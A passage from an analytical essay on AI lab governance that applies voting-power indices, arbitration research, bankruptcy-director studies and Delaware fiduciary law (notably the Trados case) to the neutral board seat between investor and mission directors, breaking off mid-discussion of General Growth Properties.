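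A boardroom is less rigid than an arbitration hearing, because a neutral director can suggest her own compromise. Whether that helps depends on how she chooses it. If she splits the difference between the two proposals, each bloc gains by exaggerating, and Armstrong shows that the offers then move apart without limit. If she relies on her own judgment, the blocs have less to gain from exaggerating. In *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, Brams and Merrill (1986) found that offers could converge completely under a mixed procedure that lets the arbitrator impose her own view whenever it lies outside the two offers.

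A neutral director cannot impose an outcome with one vote, but if she can put forward her own motions, she can get close to the one she prefers. This holds as long as the dispute can be placed on a single scale and each bloc prefers her compromise to its rival's proposal. Suppose the blocs propose 40 and 60. If she prefers 30, the mission bloc, which wants 10, would join her in voting for it. If she prefers 50, she can tell each bloc that she will support the other's proposal unless it accepts 50. When she can do this, the outcome depends more on her opinion and less on the blocs' bargaining.

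### How much power does the seat carry?

Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, describes a council whose three members have 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two of them make a majority, so all three have equal power despite their unequal shares.

The Shapley-Shubik index measures voting power. If voters join the yes side one at a time, the voter who first gives the motion enough votes to pass is the pivot. A voter's index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is the pivot, so all the voters' indexes add up to 1. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the measure in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, partly because a voting system can conceal a bias that its designers never intended.

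If a board has two investor directors, two mission directors and one neutral director, and each pair votes as a bloc, it has in effect three voters. A motion needs three votes to pass. The three voters can join in support of a motion in six possible orders, and the second to join is always the pivot, because that voter completes the majority. Each voter comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a power index of one-third. HKUST's *Mathematical Models in Economics and Finance*, a set of university lecture notes, lists this arrangement as equal in power to three people with one vote each.

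On a nine-seat board with three investor directors, three mission directors and three neutrals who vote independently, five votes pass a motion. If each bloc votes together, there are five separate voters, who can line up in 120 orders. The investor bloc is the pivot when the voters ahead of it already have two, three or four votes, which happens in 36 orders, or 0.30 of them. The mission bloc also has 0.30, and the three neutrals share the remaining 0.40, or about 0.13 each.

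Each neutral therefore has more power than a bloc has per seat, which is 0.10. Shapley and Shubik noticed that small shareholders likewise have more power per share than large ones when two large holders are equal in size, and concluded that such a company is "highly unstable". Each large holder can gain a lot by acquiring slightly more shares than its rival. That fits the venture data, where investors gained control of most shared boards that changed hands.

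Voting rules can change these figures completely. The table gives the index for several boards, assuming each bloc votes together and each neutral member votes alone. A dash means the board has no such member.

| Board and rule | Investor bloc | Mission bloc | Each neutral | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-1, three of five votes pass a motion | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – |
| 2-2-1, four of five votes needed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
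| 2-2-1, all five votes needed | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – |
| 2-2, neutral seat empty | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – |
| 2-2, neutral seat empty, investor chair has a casting vote | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 2-2-1 plus a chief executive, four of six votes needed | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| The same six seats, chief executive has a casting vote | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3-3-3, five of nine votes needed | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 | – |
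| 3-3-3, six of nine votes needed | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 | – |
| 3-3-3, seven of nine votes needed | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.03 | – |

Suppose a five-seat board has two investor directors, two mission directors and one neutral director. A supermajority rule requiring four votes gives the mission extra protection, because investors can no longer act without the mission bloc. But it also leaves the neutral director with nothing to decide, since the two blocs have enough votes together and no motion can pass without both. The rule suits a mission bloc that mostly wants to prevent things, but not one that needs to act against the investors' wishes, for example by replacing a chief executive who ignores safety problems.

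A casting vote makes no difference while all five directors vote, since five votes can't tie. It becomes decisive when the neutral seat is empty. An investor chair with a casting vote then controls the board until both sides agree on a new neutral director, which gives the investors a reason to keep rejecting candidates. On the six-seat board, a casting vote gives the chief executive all the power that the neutral director would have had. When the two blocs disagree, the side the chief executive joins has at least three of the six votes and wins any tie, so the neutral director's vote never changes the result.

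The index gives the neutral director one-third both when three votes pass a motion and when all five are needed, even though in the second case the director can only block. Napel also cautions that such an index describes the rules and may help little in predicting a particular vote. The index treats every order as equally likely, but investors and mission directors will disagree about some subjects far more than others, so a neutral director might decide many votes or hardly any.

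The index also doesn't measure influence over what people propose. In the release dispute, moving the director's view by 20 points moved both proposals by 20 points, even though her index stayed at one-third. The shift in the proposals is probably a better guide than the index to what a mission body could gain or lose from its choice of neutral director.

### Is the midpoint the right decision?

In Broughman's model, an action is efficient if it maximizes the combined payoff to the founder and the investor, and the impartial outsider prefers that action. For a startup choosing between two buyers, this measure leaves out little of importance. But the harm from releasing a dangerous AI system would fall largely on people who have no seat on the board and take no part in the bargaining, so a compromise that is fair to a lab's two blocs could still be a terrible decision.

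Suppose the benefits of release to investors and the harm to the public follow the same curves as the payoffs in Broughman's example, with 0 best for the public and 100 best for the investors. The best decision is 50 if both sides have equally large stakes, 25 if the public's stake is three times as large as the investors', and 10 if it is nine times as large. The neutral director would arrive at those answers only if the mission directors' stake in the bargaining were as large as the public's stake in the outcome. That is hard to arrange because mission directors, even if they care about strangers, don't personally bear the strangers' losses and can't promise investors anything on their behalf.

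The investors' stake grows with every funding round. If it doubles while the mission side's stays the same, the action with the largest combined benefit moves from 50 to 67. An outsider who was impartial in Broughman's sense, giving both sides equal weight, would then favor faster releases because investors had more money at stake.

The midpoint can also be too cautious. If a new system would help doctors and does little harm, delay hurts outsiders too, and the best answer might be 85. The distance between the two blocs' positions does not show how dangerous the system is, and arbitration theory was not designed to assess that danger. Armstrong explicitly leaves aside whether a settlement is economically efficient or merely a workable compromise.

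Arbitrators can be instructed to consider outsiders. Trainor describes police pay disputes in New Jersey in the early 1990s, when the law required arbitrators to weigh the public interest and the financial consequences. Mayors and taxpayers still complained that police pay was rising faster than inflation. Trainor largely blames the towns, which lost because they made unreasonably low offers. An arbitrator who must choose between two offers can't rescue a side that argues its case badly, even if that side represents the public. At a lab, it would therefore matter a great deal how well the mission bloc framed its proposals.

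The best reply to the midpoint objection is to compare the neutral seat with what investors would otherwise demand. If investors control the lab in the release dispute, they choose 90, and the mission body can't afford to buy a delay. With a neutral director, the result is 40 or 60. If the right answer is 25, both are much closer to it than 90. Even with the director who leans toward release, the result is 60 or 80. The mission bloc's reasons for caution would affect the decision even if it didn't win the whole argument.

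I find this reply persuasive for questions of degree, such as how many weeks to test or how widely to offer access.

The case for a neutral director is much weaker when harm has a threshold. If any release beyond 30 lets criminals copy the system, then 40 and 60 are as bad as 90, and moderating the decision achieves nothing. The case also fails when the investors are right. If the best answer is 85, investor control comes closer to it than the neutral director does.

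Giving a third person the deciding vote can also be compared with leaving the mission bloc in control. If the right answer is 25, a board controlled by that bloc would choose 10, which is as close to 25 as 40 is and much closer than 60. On these numbers, a mission body that already has a majority should keep it. It might still give up the majority to raise money, because investors won't fund the lab unless they expect to get their investment back.

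Broughman predicts that companies will keep founder control as long as investors can recover their money under it, then move to a neutral director, and accept investor control only when nothing else will attract enough funding. Greater divergence between the two sides' interests also pushes companies toward investor control. Labs that need enormous sums, and whose mission bloc sometimes wants to turn down profit, therefore look like strong candidates for investor control.

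Whether investors accept a neutral director depends on the size of their investment relative to the profits they expect under that director. A lab could raise tens of billions of dollars and keep a neutral seat if investors believed that careful releases would still earn the money back. If they believed that only the fastest releases would, they would have little reason to accept a neutral director whose views they could predict.

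## Does control of nomination and renewal tilt the seat?

Two blocs that agree to a neutral seat still have to fill it, and somebody later has to decide whether the director stays. Either step could tilt the seat, so that a formally neutral director leans steadily toward one side. When both sides can refuse any name, who writes the shortlist usually matters less than what happens while the seat is empty.

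### While the seat is empty

In the release dispute described earlier, positions ran from 0 (indefinite delay) to 100 (immediate release). The mission bloc wanted 10 and the investors wanted 90. When both blocs know exactly where the neutral director stands, the board ends up at her preferred point, so a single number describes each candidate. Assume that both blocs know every candidate's number, that either can veto any candidate, and that each cares only about how close the result is to its own preferred point.

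Suppose the lab's managers may release a system unless the board votes to stop them. With the neutral seat empty, a motion to stop them fails two-two, and they release the system after brief tests. Call that result 80, on a scale where higher numbers favor the investors. The mission body would like a candidate at 50, but the investors would veto her because they can get 80 by leaving the seat empty. The mission body would veto a candidate at 90 for the same reason, though the investors would welcome her. Only a candidate at 80 survives both vetoes, and appointing her has the same result as leaving the seat empty.

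Now suppose the lab's charter fixes a testing period that neither bloc can change alone, so the period stays at 50 while the seat is empty. The table shows what happens to four candidates under each rule.

| Candidate's leaning | If an empty seat means 80 | If an empty seat means 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Investors refuse; result 80 | Investors refuse; result 50 |
| 50 | Investors refuse; result 80 | Nobody refuses; result 50 |
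| 80 | Nobody refuses; result 80 | Mission body refuses; result 50 |
| 90 | Mission body refuses; result 80 | Mission body refuses; result 50 |

The result is the same in every row of a column. Whether the mission body fills the shortlist with people at 20 or the investors fill it with people at 90, the board ends up where the vacancy rule puts it. An investor chair with a casting vote is the extreme case, since an empty seat then puts the board at 90.

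On most real boards, an empty seat also harms both sides, because a deadlocked board may be unable to approve a budget or hire a chief executive. If an empty seat leaves the outcome at 80 and each side would give up 10 points to avoid deadlock, both would accept anyone from 70 to 90. Control of the shortlist matters within that range, because the investors would offer only people at 90 and the mission body only people at 70.

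The range can also be asymmetrical. If the lab can't issue new shares until somebody fills the seat, the investors might give up 30 points to allow a share sale, while the mission body gives up none. Both would then accept anyone from 50 to 80, and a mission body that wrote the shortlist could get 50. So a mission body negotiating over a neutral seat should probably bargain harder over the vacancy rule than over who proposes names.

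A template clause for startup contracts from Ezel, a vendor of legal templates, leaves the seat empty if a group fails to name someone within a set period, for which it suggests 30 days. A side that prefers an empty seat can therefore get one by not naming anyone. According to the venture firm CRV, founders and investors frequently close a financing with the independent seat still vacant, and they have equal numbers on the board until they fill it.

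The standard venture contract instead re-elects the sitting neutral director if the two sides can't agree on a replacement, so her own leaning becomes the fallback. A director at 50 is safe because each side will veto any replacement who leans toward the other. A director whom everyone took for 50 but who turns out to be 70 is just as safe, because the investors will veto any replacement closer to the middle.

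A vacancy rule can also cancel a veto. In 2014 Britain's financial regulator required certain listed companies with a controlling shareholder to put each independent director to two votes, one of all shareholders and one of everybody except the controller. If the two votes conflicted, the company could hold a single vote of all shareholders 90 to 120 days later. A controller with a majority would win that vote, so the small shareholders could only delay the director's election by three or four months.

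Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, are less worried about deadlock because they expect the two sides to agree on somebody eventually and think the threat of deadlock discourages a controller from proposing people the other side would reject. That seems right when an empty seat hurts both sides about equally, but it's much less convincing when one side is comfortable leaving the seat empty.

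### When one side knows the candidates better

We have assumed so far that both sides can judge every candidate correctly. In practice, a person's views on how fast to release an AI system are harder to find out than their employment history.

Suppose nine candidates all look like 50 to the mission body, but their real leanings run from 30 to 70 in steps of five. Only the investors know each candidate's real leaning, perhaps because they have served with them on other boards. If the investors write the shortlist, they name the person at 70, who leans furthest their way. The mission body sees no reason to object, because an empty seat also counts as 50. If the mission body instead lists all nine and lets the investors choose, they pick the same person.

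Letting each side strike four names, then drawing at random from those left, helps only a little. The investors strike the four lowest. The mission body lacks the investors' information and strikes blindly, so each of the other five is equally likely to win, and the average result is 60. If the mission body had that information, it would strike the four highest, leaving only the person at 50.

A mission body that suspects this can protect itself by assuming that any candidate the investors are keen on stands at 70, and refusing that candidate unless an empty seat would be worse. But it would also have to turn down a real 50 whom the investors had proposed in good faith, because it can't tell a 50 from a 70.

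Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, measured how much this kind of advantage is worth. Americans who accuse their financial adviser of fraud or bad trading usually have to go to arbitration run by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, because their contracts rule out a lawsuit. Neither side controls nomination. FINRA draws a random list of potential arbitrators, typically ten for each place on the panel. The consumer and the brokerage firm each strike some names and rank the others, and FINRA appoints the candidates with the best combined rankings.

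Egan and colleagues collected 4,699 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. They scored each arbitrator by comparing his or her awards with those of other arbitrators in the same place and time, adjusting for the type of allegation, the financial product and the adviser's record. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed. In a median case, with $240,000 at stake, that comes to $33,600.

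Egan and colleagues had the complete random lists of arbitrators for 536 cases. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be picked than those who gave above-average awards. If consumers and firms knew the arbitrators equally well, each would strike the other's favorites, and leaning toward the industry would not help an arbitrator get picked.

Comparing arbitrators on the same list for the same case deals with much of the objection that some are simply suited to disputes that deserve small awards. A rule change also helps answer it. In 2007, FINRA limited each side to four strikes per list after years of allowing unlimited ones, and the firms' advantage fell by more than half. Consumers who hired lawyers specializing in this kind of arbitration got arbitrators whose awards generally ran 8 points higher than those of the arbitrators unrepresented consumers got.

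FINRA sends consumers a report on every arbitrator on the list, covering employment, education, conflicts and past cases, so a determined consumer could in principle have repeated the whole calculation. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private "strike lists" built from experience. A mission body with a detailed file on every candidate might likewise know much less than an investor who has watched the candidates vote.

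The second part of the study is more troubling for anyone designing a neutral seat. Arbitrators earn a fee only when the parties choose them, so they have a reason to make themselves more likely to be chosen. Egan and colleagues built a model in which each arbitrator has a private idea of a fair award and decides how far to depart from it to win work. When only the firms can tell arbitrators apart, each arbitrator wants to look slightly friendlier to firms than the others. If arbitrators cared only about money, they would all become as friendly to the industry as possible. In the model, a sense of fairness holds them back, and the study uses data to estimate how strongly.

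By their estimates, consumers receive 53% of what they claim on average, and would receive 61% if neither side had any say in choosing the arbitrator. The 8-point difference is worth about $60,000. Roughly 60% of the difference comes from firms striking the right names, and the other 40% from the whole pool of arbitrators having shifted in firms' favor. These figures depend on the model, but the logic behind them is hard to dispute. A well-informed consumer could strike names as skillfully as any firm and would still be choosing from the shifted pool. Looking for arbitrators who stand out as biased would not reveal the shift, because they would all have moved together.

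How much of this applies to an AI lab depends on which side knows more about the candidates, and that isn't obvious. Investors sit on many boards, regularly hire search firms and hear gossip about directors, while a mission body may appoint one person every few years. But the mission body's members may know far better what a candidate privately thinks about AI risk, and investors may mistake someone who leans toward the mission for a neutral candidate.

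More than 7,000 arbitrators, many of them current or former financial advisers, compete for cases that often pay a couple of thousand dollars. Candidates for a lab's board would be few and mostly well off, so they would be less likely to change their opinions for the fee, though they might for the prestige.

### Neutrals hired by one side

Arbitration shows a tilt when both sides formally take part in choosing the neutral person, and American bankruptcies show what can happen when one side hires that person alone.

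Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and sometimes take large sums out before the company fails. The creditors may then want to sue the owners. The board can't credibly decide whether to allow a suit, because the owners chose its members. So the company adds one or two outside experts to the board shortly before filing for Chapter 11, the court process for reorganizing a company's debts, and gives them power over the dispute. Ellias, Kamar and Kastiel call these people "bankruptcy directors" in *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors* (2023).

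When the shoe retailer Nine West failed, creditors alleged that its owner had taken more than $1 billion from them. Two new directors with no previous ties to the company or its owner took charge of the claims, blocked the creditors from suing on their own, and settled for about $100 million. The private equity owners of the department store group Neiman Marcus had moved an online retailer, MyTheresa, out of creditors' reach. Two new directors each received $250,000 plus $500 an hour to handle the matter. The creditors' committee valued the transferred assets at about $1 billion, and the one new director who remained negotiated a settlement worth $172 million. Four months after Neiman Marcus left bankruptcy, the owners listed MyTheresa's shares at a valuation of $2.2 billion.

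The settlement may still have been reasonable at the time. The committee accepted it, the economy was in the middle of the pandemic, and the owners said that no buyer had offered more than $500 million for MyTheresa a year earlier. Individual cases can't show how often neutral directors favor one side, so Ellias and colleagues also assembled data on 454 large companies that filed for bankruptcy between 2004 and 2019, 78 of which told the court they had a bankruptcy director. The share rose from 3.7% in 2004 to 48.3% in 2019.

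Unsecured creditors, whose loans are not tied to any particular asset, recovered an average of 28% of their claims in cases with a bankruptcy director and 37% in cases without one. That difference could be due to chance. After Ellias and colleagues controlled for debts, private equity ownership and other features of the case, recoveries were about 20% lower with a bankruptcy director, a statistically significant difference.

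It doesn't prove that the directors caused the losses, as the three acknowledge. Companies in worse trouble may be more likely to hire bankruptcy directors, and so may owners who took more out of the company. If soft settlements with owners explained the gap, recoveries should be lowest where the director had investigated the owners, but accounting for these investigations made no significant difference. The three suggest that companies may underreport such investigations, or that the directors lower recoveries in some other way. They also did not find the promised benefits, since cases with bankruptcy directors were not significantly shorter and creditors did not file significantly fewer objections.

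*The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors* itself notes that supporters credit bankruptcy directors with speeding up reorganizations and saving jobs. *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors and the Evolution of Corporate Governance* (2026), a review for practitioners, reports the argument that they bring expertise existing directors often lack. But Miller (2024) asks whether directors can be independent of the people who appointed them when they must investigate or bargain with those same people. Ellias, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Creditors Hurt When Independent Directors Guide Bankruptcies* (2021), found it hard to believe that anyone could.

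The bankruptcy of Payless, another shoe retailer, shows a subtler problem. Its bankruptcy director investigated $350 million in payments to the owners, and his lawyer told the court that he had avoided taking a public position so that he could mediate. The company's financing required it to leave bankruptcy within 90 days, and the creditors settled for $21 million. A mediator who waits for agreement as a deadline approaches helps whichever side would be hurt less by missing it. A lab that needs to close a funding round by the end of the month could put its neutral director in the same position.

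Ellias and colleagues want judges to treat a bankruptcy director as independent only if an overwhelming majority of the creditors at risk, roughly two-thirds, support the appointment. Something like this had already happened in five of their cases. Their remedy would make a director chosen by one side acceptable to both, as a neutral director at a lab would be from the start. The bankruptcy evidence is therefore a warning about what the lab seat could become if one side gradually took over the choice. A side can begin to take over without any formal right to choose, for example by sharing its views of the candidates, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's board.

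### Renewal

Bebchuk and Hamdani study public companies with a controlling shareholder who can choose the whole board. Independent directors at these companies are supposed to protect the other shareholders, for instance when the controller sells the company an asset at a suspicious price. Yet the controller decides whether they get the job, keep it or lose it early. Bebchuk and Hamdani accept that integrity and professional pride also influence directors, and they cite research from Korea, India and elsewhere suggesting that independent directors raise the value of controlled companies. But they argue that the law should not give directors a standing reason to please the person they are meant to watch.

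Controlling shareholders rarely threaten directors openly, though a Delaware court found that the one at the food company Dole had threatened a director who opposed his deal. Often a controller doesn't need to say anything, and one with good lawyers would give some other reason for dropping a director.

In the release dispute, suppose a neutral director at 50 wants to stay, her yearly renewal needs both sides' consent, and an empty seat would lead to 80. The investors do better by letting her term lapse unless she has moved to 80, and she can work that out without anyone telling her. If an empty seat would lead to 20, the mission body would have the same leverage over her.

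Bebchuk and Hamdani treat appointing a director, renewing the appointment and ending it early as separate decisions. They compare several systems, simplified here. "Small shareholders" means all shareholders except the controller.

| System | Appointment | Renewal | Early removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, by default | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| United Kingdom, 2014 rules | Both must agree | Both must agree | Controller |
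| Israel | Both must agree | Small shareholders can renew alone | Both must agree |
| American Stock Exchange, 1976 rules for a quarter of the board | Small shareholders | Small shareholders | Small shareholders |

In the British system, a controller needs the small shareholders' consent to appoint or renew an independent director but can remove her without it. Bebchuk and Hamdani think even a veto at every stage may not be enough, because the controller knows more about the candidates and has a strong incentive to vote, while small shareholders are scattered and often don't bother to vote. Earlier research by Hamdani and Yafeh found that Israeli institutional investors did not vote on directors even when the law gave them a veto.

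They therefore propose that both sides approve the first appointment, but the small shareholders alone decide on renewal and removal. The controller has already judged the person fit for the job, and from then on the director has little reason to please the controller. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) have since built a broader set of protections on the same idea.

The proposal doesn't fully fit a lab whose board is split evenly. Bebchuk and Hamdani would leave the controller with a majority of the board, and their specially protected directors would take the lead only on transactions where the controller has a conflict of interest. On a two-two-one board, the neutral director settles every dispute between the blocs. If the mission body alone could renew her, it would in time nearly have a majority, and investors would foresee that before signing.

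A single long term with no renewal removes a director's incentive to please anyone in order to stay. But when the term ends, the two sides must still agree on a successor, and if an empty seat suits the investors, they have no reason to agree. Keeping the old director until a successor is chosen fills the gap, but then whichever side prefers her can keep her indefinitely by rejecting every replacement.

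The solution is to let a body outside both blocs fill the seat if they haven't agreed by a deadline. That body's likely choice then becomes the fallback. If both sides expect it to choose someone near 50, neither can gain by holding out, so they may as well agree on someone at 50 themselves. They would still have to agree on the outside body, and would probably fight over that too, but they could do so at the start, before either knew which disputes were coming.

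### Pay and the next job

A director's fee, however large, gives either side a hold over her only if it depends on her being chosen again. In Egan and colleagues' model, doubling arbitrators' fees lowers consumers' awards by about 6 points, because arbitrators have more to lose by displeasing the firms. Cutting fees by a quarter raises awards by about 1 point. FINRA had considered raising fees to help consumers, which would have worked if consumers had been as well informed as firms.

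For a lab, this suggests setting the neutral director's pay for her whole term at the start, so that neither bloc can later use it to reward or punish her. If the lab pays her in shares, she gains when its value rises, which on many questions would incline her toward the investors even if the mission body chose her. Whether a court would object depends on whom she must legally serve, the subject of Delaware's *Trados* ruling.

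A director's hope of other jobs is harder to control by contract. Company law usually focuses on past favors and existing ties between a director and a controlling shareholder. In *Beyond Beholden*, Lin (2019) argues that it should also cover future favors. She finds that controllers go on to appoint their supposedly independent directors to senior posts and to the boards of other companies they control. According to Lin, such rewards are more likely when the controller has many companies and concentrated decision-making, so a rich founder with ten companies can promise more than a committee with one.

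The future favors an independent director at an AI lab might receive come mostly from the investors. A large venture firm or technology company can offer seats on many boards, while a mission body typically oversees one lab. The mission body could perhaps offer introductions to foundations or research institutes, but these are usually worth less money.

Ellias and colleagues found a developed market of this kind in bankruptcy. Fifteen people in their data held 252 independent directorships between them, with a median of 13 each. Two law firms represented nearly half of the bankrupt companies that had one of these people on the board, and such firms often suggest candidates to the owners. Ellias and colleagues call the resulting pressure "auditioning bias" because a director's conduct in one case can influence whether they are chosen for the next. This bias can affect even a director with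 no tie to the current owner.

Startups look safer in this respect, because most of their independent directors held only one startup board seat during the years studied. AI labs also have no market for professional neutral directors. If many labs adopted the seat, one could develop, and the search firms and lawyers who supplied the candidates would contribute to the tilt.

### Reputation for fairness

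The same hope of future work can also make neutrals fairer. Unions and employers have jointly chosen arbitrators for decades and know them well. Researchers found these arbitrators close to interchangeable, as one would expect if any who visibly favored one side lost work.

Egan and colleagues agree that this works when both sides are informed. In their model, if consumers were well informed, the average award would be about 60% of the claim, almost exactly what arbitrators themselves consider fair. The variance of awards would be 68% lower than the variance of arbitrators' own views, because both sides would have struck the candidates with extreme views. Higher pay and more strikes would then help as well. On this account, the person in the neutral seat doesn't need to be exceptionally virtuous, as long as she wants both sides to hire her again.

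The bankruptcy cases suggest that a public record rewards fairness only if both sides do the hiring. Bankruptcy dockets are public, so anyone can read a director's record. Ellias and colleagues think this makes the bias worse, since private equity firms can see which directors got cheap settlements for other owners.

A lab with a real double veto meets that condition, and is better placed than either of these examples in one way. Bebchuk and Hamdani worry that the controller's advantage grows at renewal, because it has seen the director at work and outside shareholders haven't. Both blocs have directors on a lab's board, so the mission body sees the neutral director at work as much as the investors do. The risk that the director secretly favors one side is therefore greatest at the first appointment and shrinks later.

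That is a reason to make the first term short, if an outside body can fill the seat when the blocs disagree. Without such a body, a short first term just gives one side an earlier chance to threaten to leave the director's seat empty.

However, concern for reputation only restrains a director who wants another job of the same kind, and there are few leading labs. A retired judge or scientist might want nothing further from either bloc. She would be hard to reward or punish, but the blocs would have to rely almost entirely on what they knew about her when they chose her.

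## Whom must the neutral director legally serve?

Every director of a Delaware company has a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to use the position for someone else's benefit. Directors don't owe this duty to the group that nominated them or to the two blocs together, so even a retired judge who wants nothing from either bloc can't simply choose a compromise between them.

### Loyalty to the company and its stockholders

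Laster (2013), the Court of Chancery judge who decided *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation*, explained directors' duties in a company with venture investors. Directors owe the company and its stockholders a duty of care, which means making informed and prudent decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own and everyone else's. They should aim to increase the company's long-term value for its "residual claimants", who receive whatever remains after it has met its fixed obligations. These are normally the holders of common stock, the ordinary shares that founders and employees tend to own. Directors may raise wages or give to charity, but only if they expect the company to benefit eventually.

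Nomination doesn't change whom a director must serve. A venture capitalist on a startup's board owes the startup undiluted loyalty, even though he also owes loyalty to the fund he works for. If their interests differ, he has a conflict.

The duty fits badly with the idea of a director as a mediator. Venture investors usually hold preferred stock, which gives them a fixed sum, the liquidation preference, before common stockholders receive anything from a sale. Laster cites an example by Broughman and Fried in which the preference is $50 million. A buyer offers $45 million today, and in a year the company will be worth either $90 million or nothing, with equal probability.

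| Choice | Investors get | Common stockholders get | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell today | $45 million | $0 | $45 million |
| Wait a year (average result) | $25 million | $20 million | $45 million |

If the buyer raises the offer to $46 million, the impartial outsider in Broughman's model, who gives both sides equal weight, would vote to sell. A director following Laster's rule would normally vote to wait, because the sale leaves the common stockholders with nothing.

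Some legal scholars had proposed that directors should maximize the combined value of preferred and common stock, much as that outsider does. Laster rejected the idea because he thought it didn't explain why directors should count the contract rights of preferred stockholders but not those of creditors, employees or customers. He also expected directors to become less accountable if they had so many interests to weigh. He likewise rejected the view that directors may favor the preferred stockholders if those stockholders elected them.

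In an ordinary company, the neutral director owes a mission body even less, because it may own no stock. If she votes to delay a release, she must be able to defend the delay as good for stockholders in the long run. Often she could, since a disaster would be expensive. But concern for the public would not be enough by itself, so her legal duty favors investors no matter who nominates her.

### The sale of Trados

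Trados, a translation software company, began raising venture capital in 2000. Four investment firms designated five of its seven directors, and the other two were managers. No seat required both sides' consent, so none was neutral, but two of the firms' designees were outsiders rather than partners in the firms that chose them.

In July 2005 a competitor, SDL, bought Trados for $60 million. The preferred stockholders had a liquidation preference of $57.9 million, which would have left $2.1 million for everyone else. But the board had adopted a bonus plan to reward managers for completing a sale, and the plan took the first $7.8 million. The preferred stockholders received the remaining $52.2 million and the common stockholders received nothing. Marc Christen, who owned about 5% of the common stock, sued the directors, arguing that they should have kept the company independent.

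The bonus plan had moved the managers to the investors' side. The cofounder Jochen Hummel received about $1.1 million under the plan, compared with the roughly $0.5 million he would have received for his common stock without it. The plan also reduced each manager's bonus by whatever he earned from his shares, so managers had little reason to hold out for a price that paid common stockholders. An AI lab could accidentally do something similar if it tied bonuses to a public listing. Founder-managers whom the mission body counted on would then have a new reason to side with the investors.

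Laster examined the directors one at a time.

| Director | Position | Laster's view |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Campbell | Chief executive | Conflicted: $2.34 million from the plan and a job at SDL |
| Jochen Hummel | Cofounder and technology chief | Conflicted: about $1.1 million from the plan and a job at SDL |
| Sameer Gandhi | Partner at Sequoia, which designated him | Conflicted: owed loyalty to Sequoia's funds |
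| David Scanlan | Wachovia's designee and former partner | Conflicted: still loyal to Wachovia |
| Lisa Stone | Partner at Hg, which designated her | Conflicted: owed loyalty to Hg's funds |
| Joseph Prang | Chief executive of another company, designated by Sequoia | Conflicted: ties to Sequoia and money from the sale |
| Klaus-Dieter Laidig | Technology consultant, designated by Invision | Christen did not challenge his independence |

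Prang is the director who most resembles a startup's "independent" member. He did not work for Sequoia, but he had been president of one company it backed and was running another, whose board included Gandhi. He had invested about $300,000 in Sequoia's funds. He also owned Trados preferred stock through his investment vehicle, which received $220,633 from the sale, nearly double his annual salary. Laster concluded that Prang had a sense of "owingness" toward Sequoia.

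Laster quoted scholars who argue that independent directors in Silicon Valley generally lean toward investors, but he still required Christen to prove that Prang himself had ties that mattered. It helped Christen that Prang first denied being Sequoia's designee and then conceded it. Laster wrote that he might well have found Prang independent if Prang had been more candid. A mission body that suspected its neutral director of a general leaning toward investors would probably fail in court without equally specific evidence about that director.

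### Why the directors still won

Under the business judgment rule, courts normally presume that directors acted in good faith and on good information, and they uphold any decision with a rational basis. Because six of the seven Trados directors had conflicts, Laster instead applied the strictest test, "entire fairness", which required the directors to prove that they had dealt fairly with the common stockholders and that the price was fair.

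The directors failed badly on fair dealing. They did not set up a committee to represent the common stockholders, get an outside opinion on whether the sale was fair, or ask the common stockholders to approve it in a separate vote. Laidig, the one director whose independence nobody disputed, testified before trial that the board had never discussed the difference between common and preferred stock. At trial he tried to take this back, but Laster didn't believe him. Laidig had no disqualifying ties, yet he gave the common stockholders no protection because he did not realize that protecting them was his job. A lab that appoints a neutral director should tell her in writing whom she serves.

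The directors won because Laster found the price fair. Their expert used Campbell's own optimistic business plan and valued Trados at $51.9 million, less than the preferred stockholders' claim of $57.9 million, which was growing by 8% a year. The existing investors had refused to put in more money, as they were entitled to, and new investors would not join without them. Christen's expert arrived at a higher value, but Laster found that the expert had chosen doubtful comparisons and changed how he weighted his methods to keep the figure up. Laster decided that Trados could probably have survived but could not have grown fast enough for the common stock ever to be worth anything. The common stockholders had lost nothing of value, so the directors had not breached their duty.

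Eight years after the sale, Christen proved almost everything he alleged about how the directors behaved but recovered no damages. Laster allowed him to apply for his legal fees. The directors' punishment was mostly having to defend themselves at trial. That is a real burden, but a mission body could not count on it to stop a sale in time.

The case also gives investors a reason to want a truly independent director. Laster noted that if a properly empowered committee had approved the sale, the court might well have deferred to it. Laidig was the only director who could have served on that committee. Delaware rewrote its rules on conflicted deals in 2025, and a board with a conflicted majority now needs a committee of at least two disinterested directors to claim the protection of the new rules.

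A lab's mission directors can have conflicts too. Someone who sits on both a nonprofit's board and its company's board owes loyalty to each, just as Gandhi owed loyalty to both Sequoia and Trados. If a court found that both investor directors and both mission directors had conflicts over a sale, only the neutral director would be without one. She could cast the deciding vote, but the lab would need a second neutral director to get the protection.

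### Independent managers who could not just say no

The lenders to General Growth Properties, an American shopping mall owner, made a mistake that a mission body could easily repeat. The group held many of its malls through separate subsidiaries, each with its own mortgage, and the lenders wanted to keep these subsidiaries out of any bankruptcy of the parent. According to the law firm Vorys, a subsidiary therefore needed the unanimous consent of its managers, including independent ones, to file for bankruptcy.

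In 2009 the parent and many of its subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy. Before the filing, as the National Law Review recounts, the parent had many of the independent managers dismissed. Their replacements, who had restructuring experience, reviewed the group's prospects and voted to file. The lenders asked the bankruptcy court in New York to throw the cases out. According to Proskauer, they argued that replacing the managers was a sign of bad faith.

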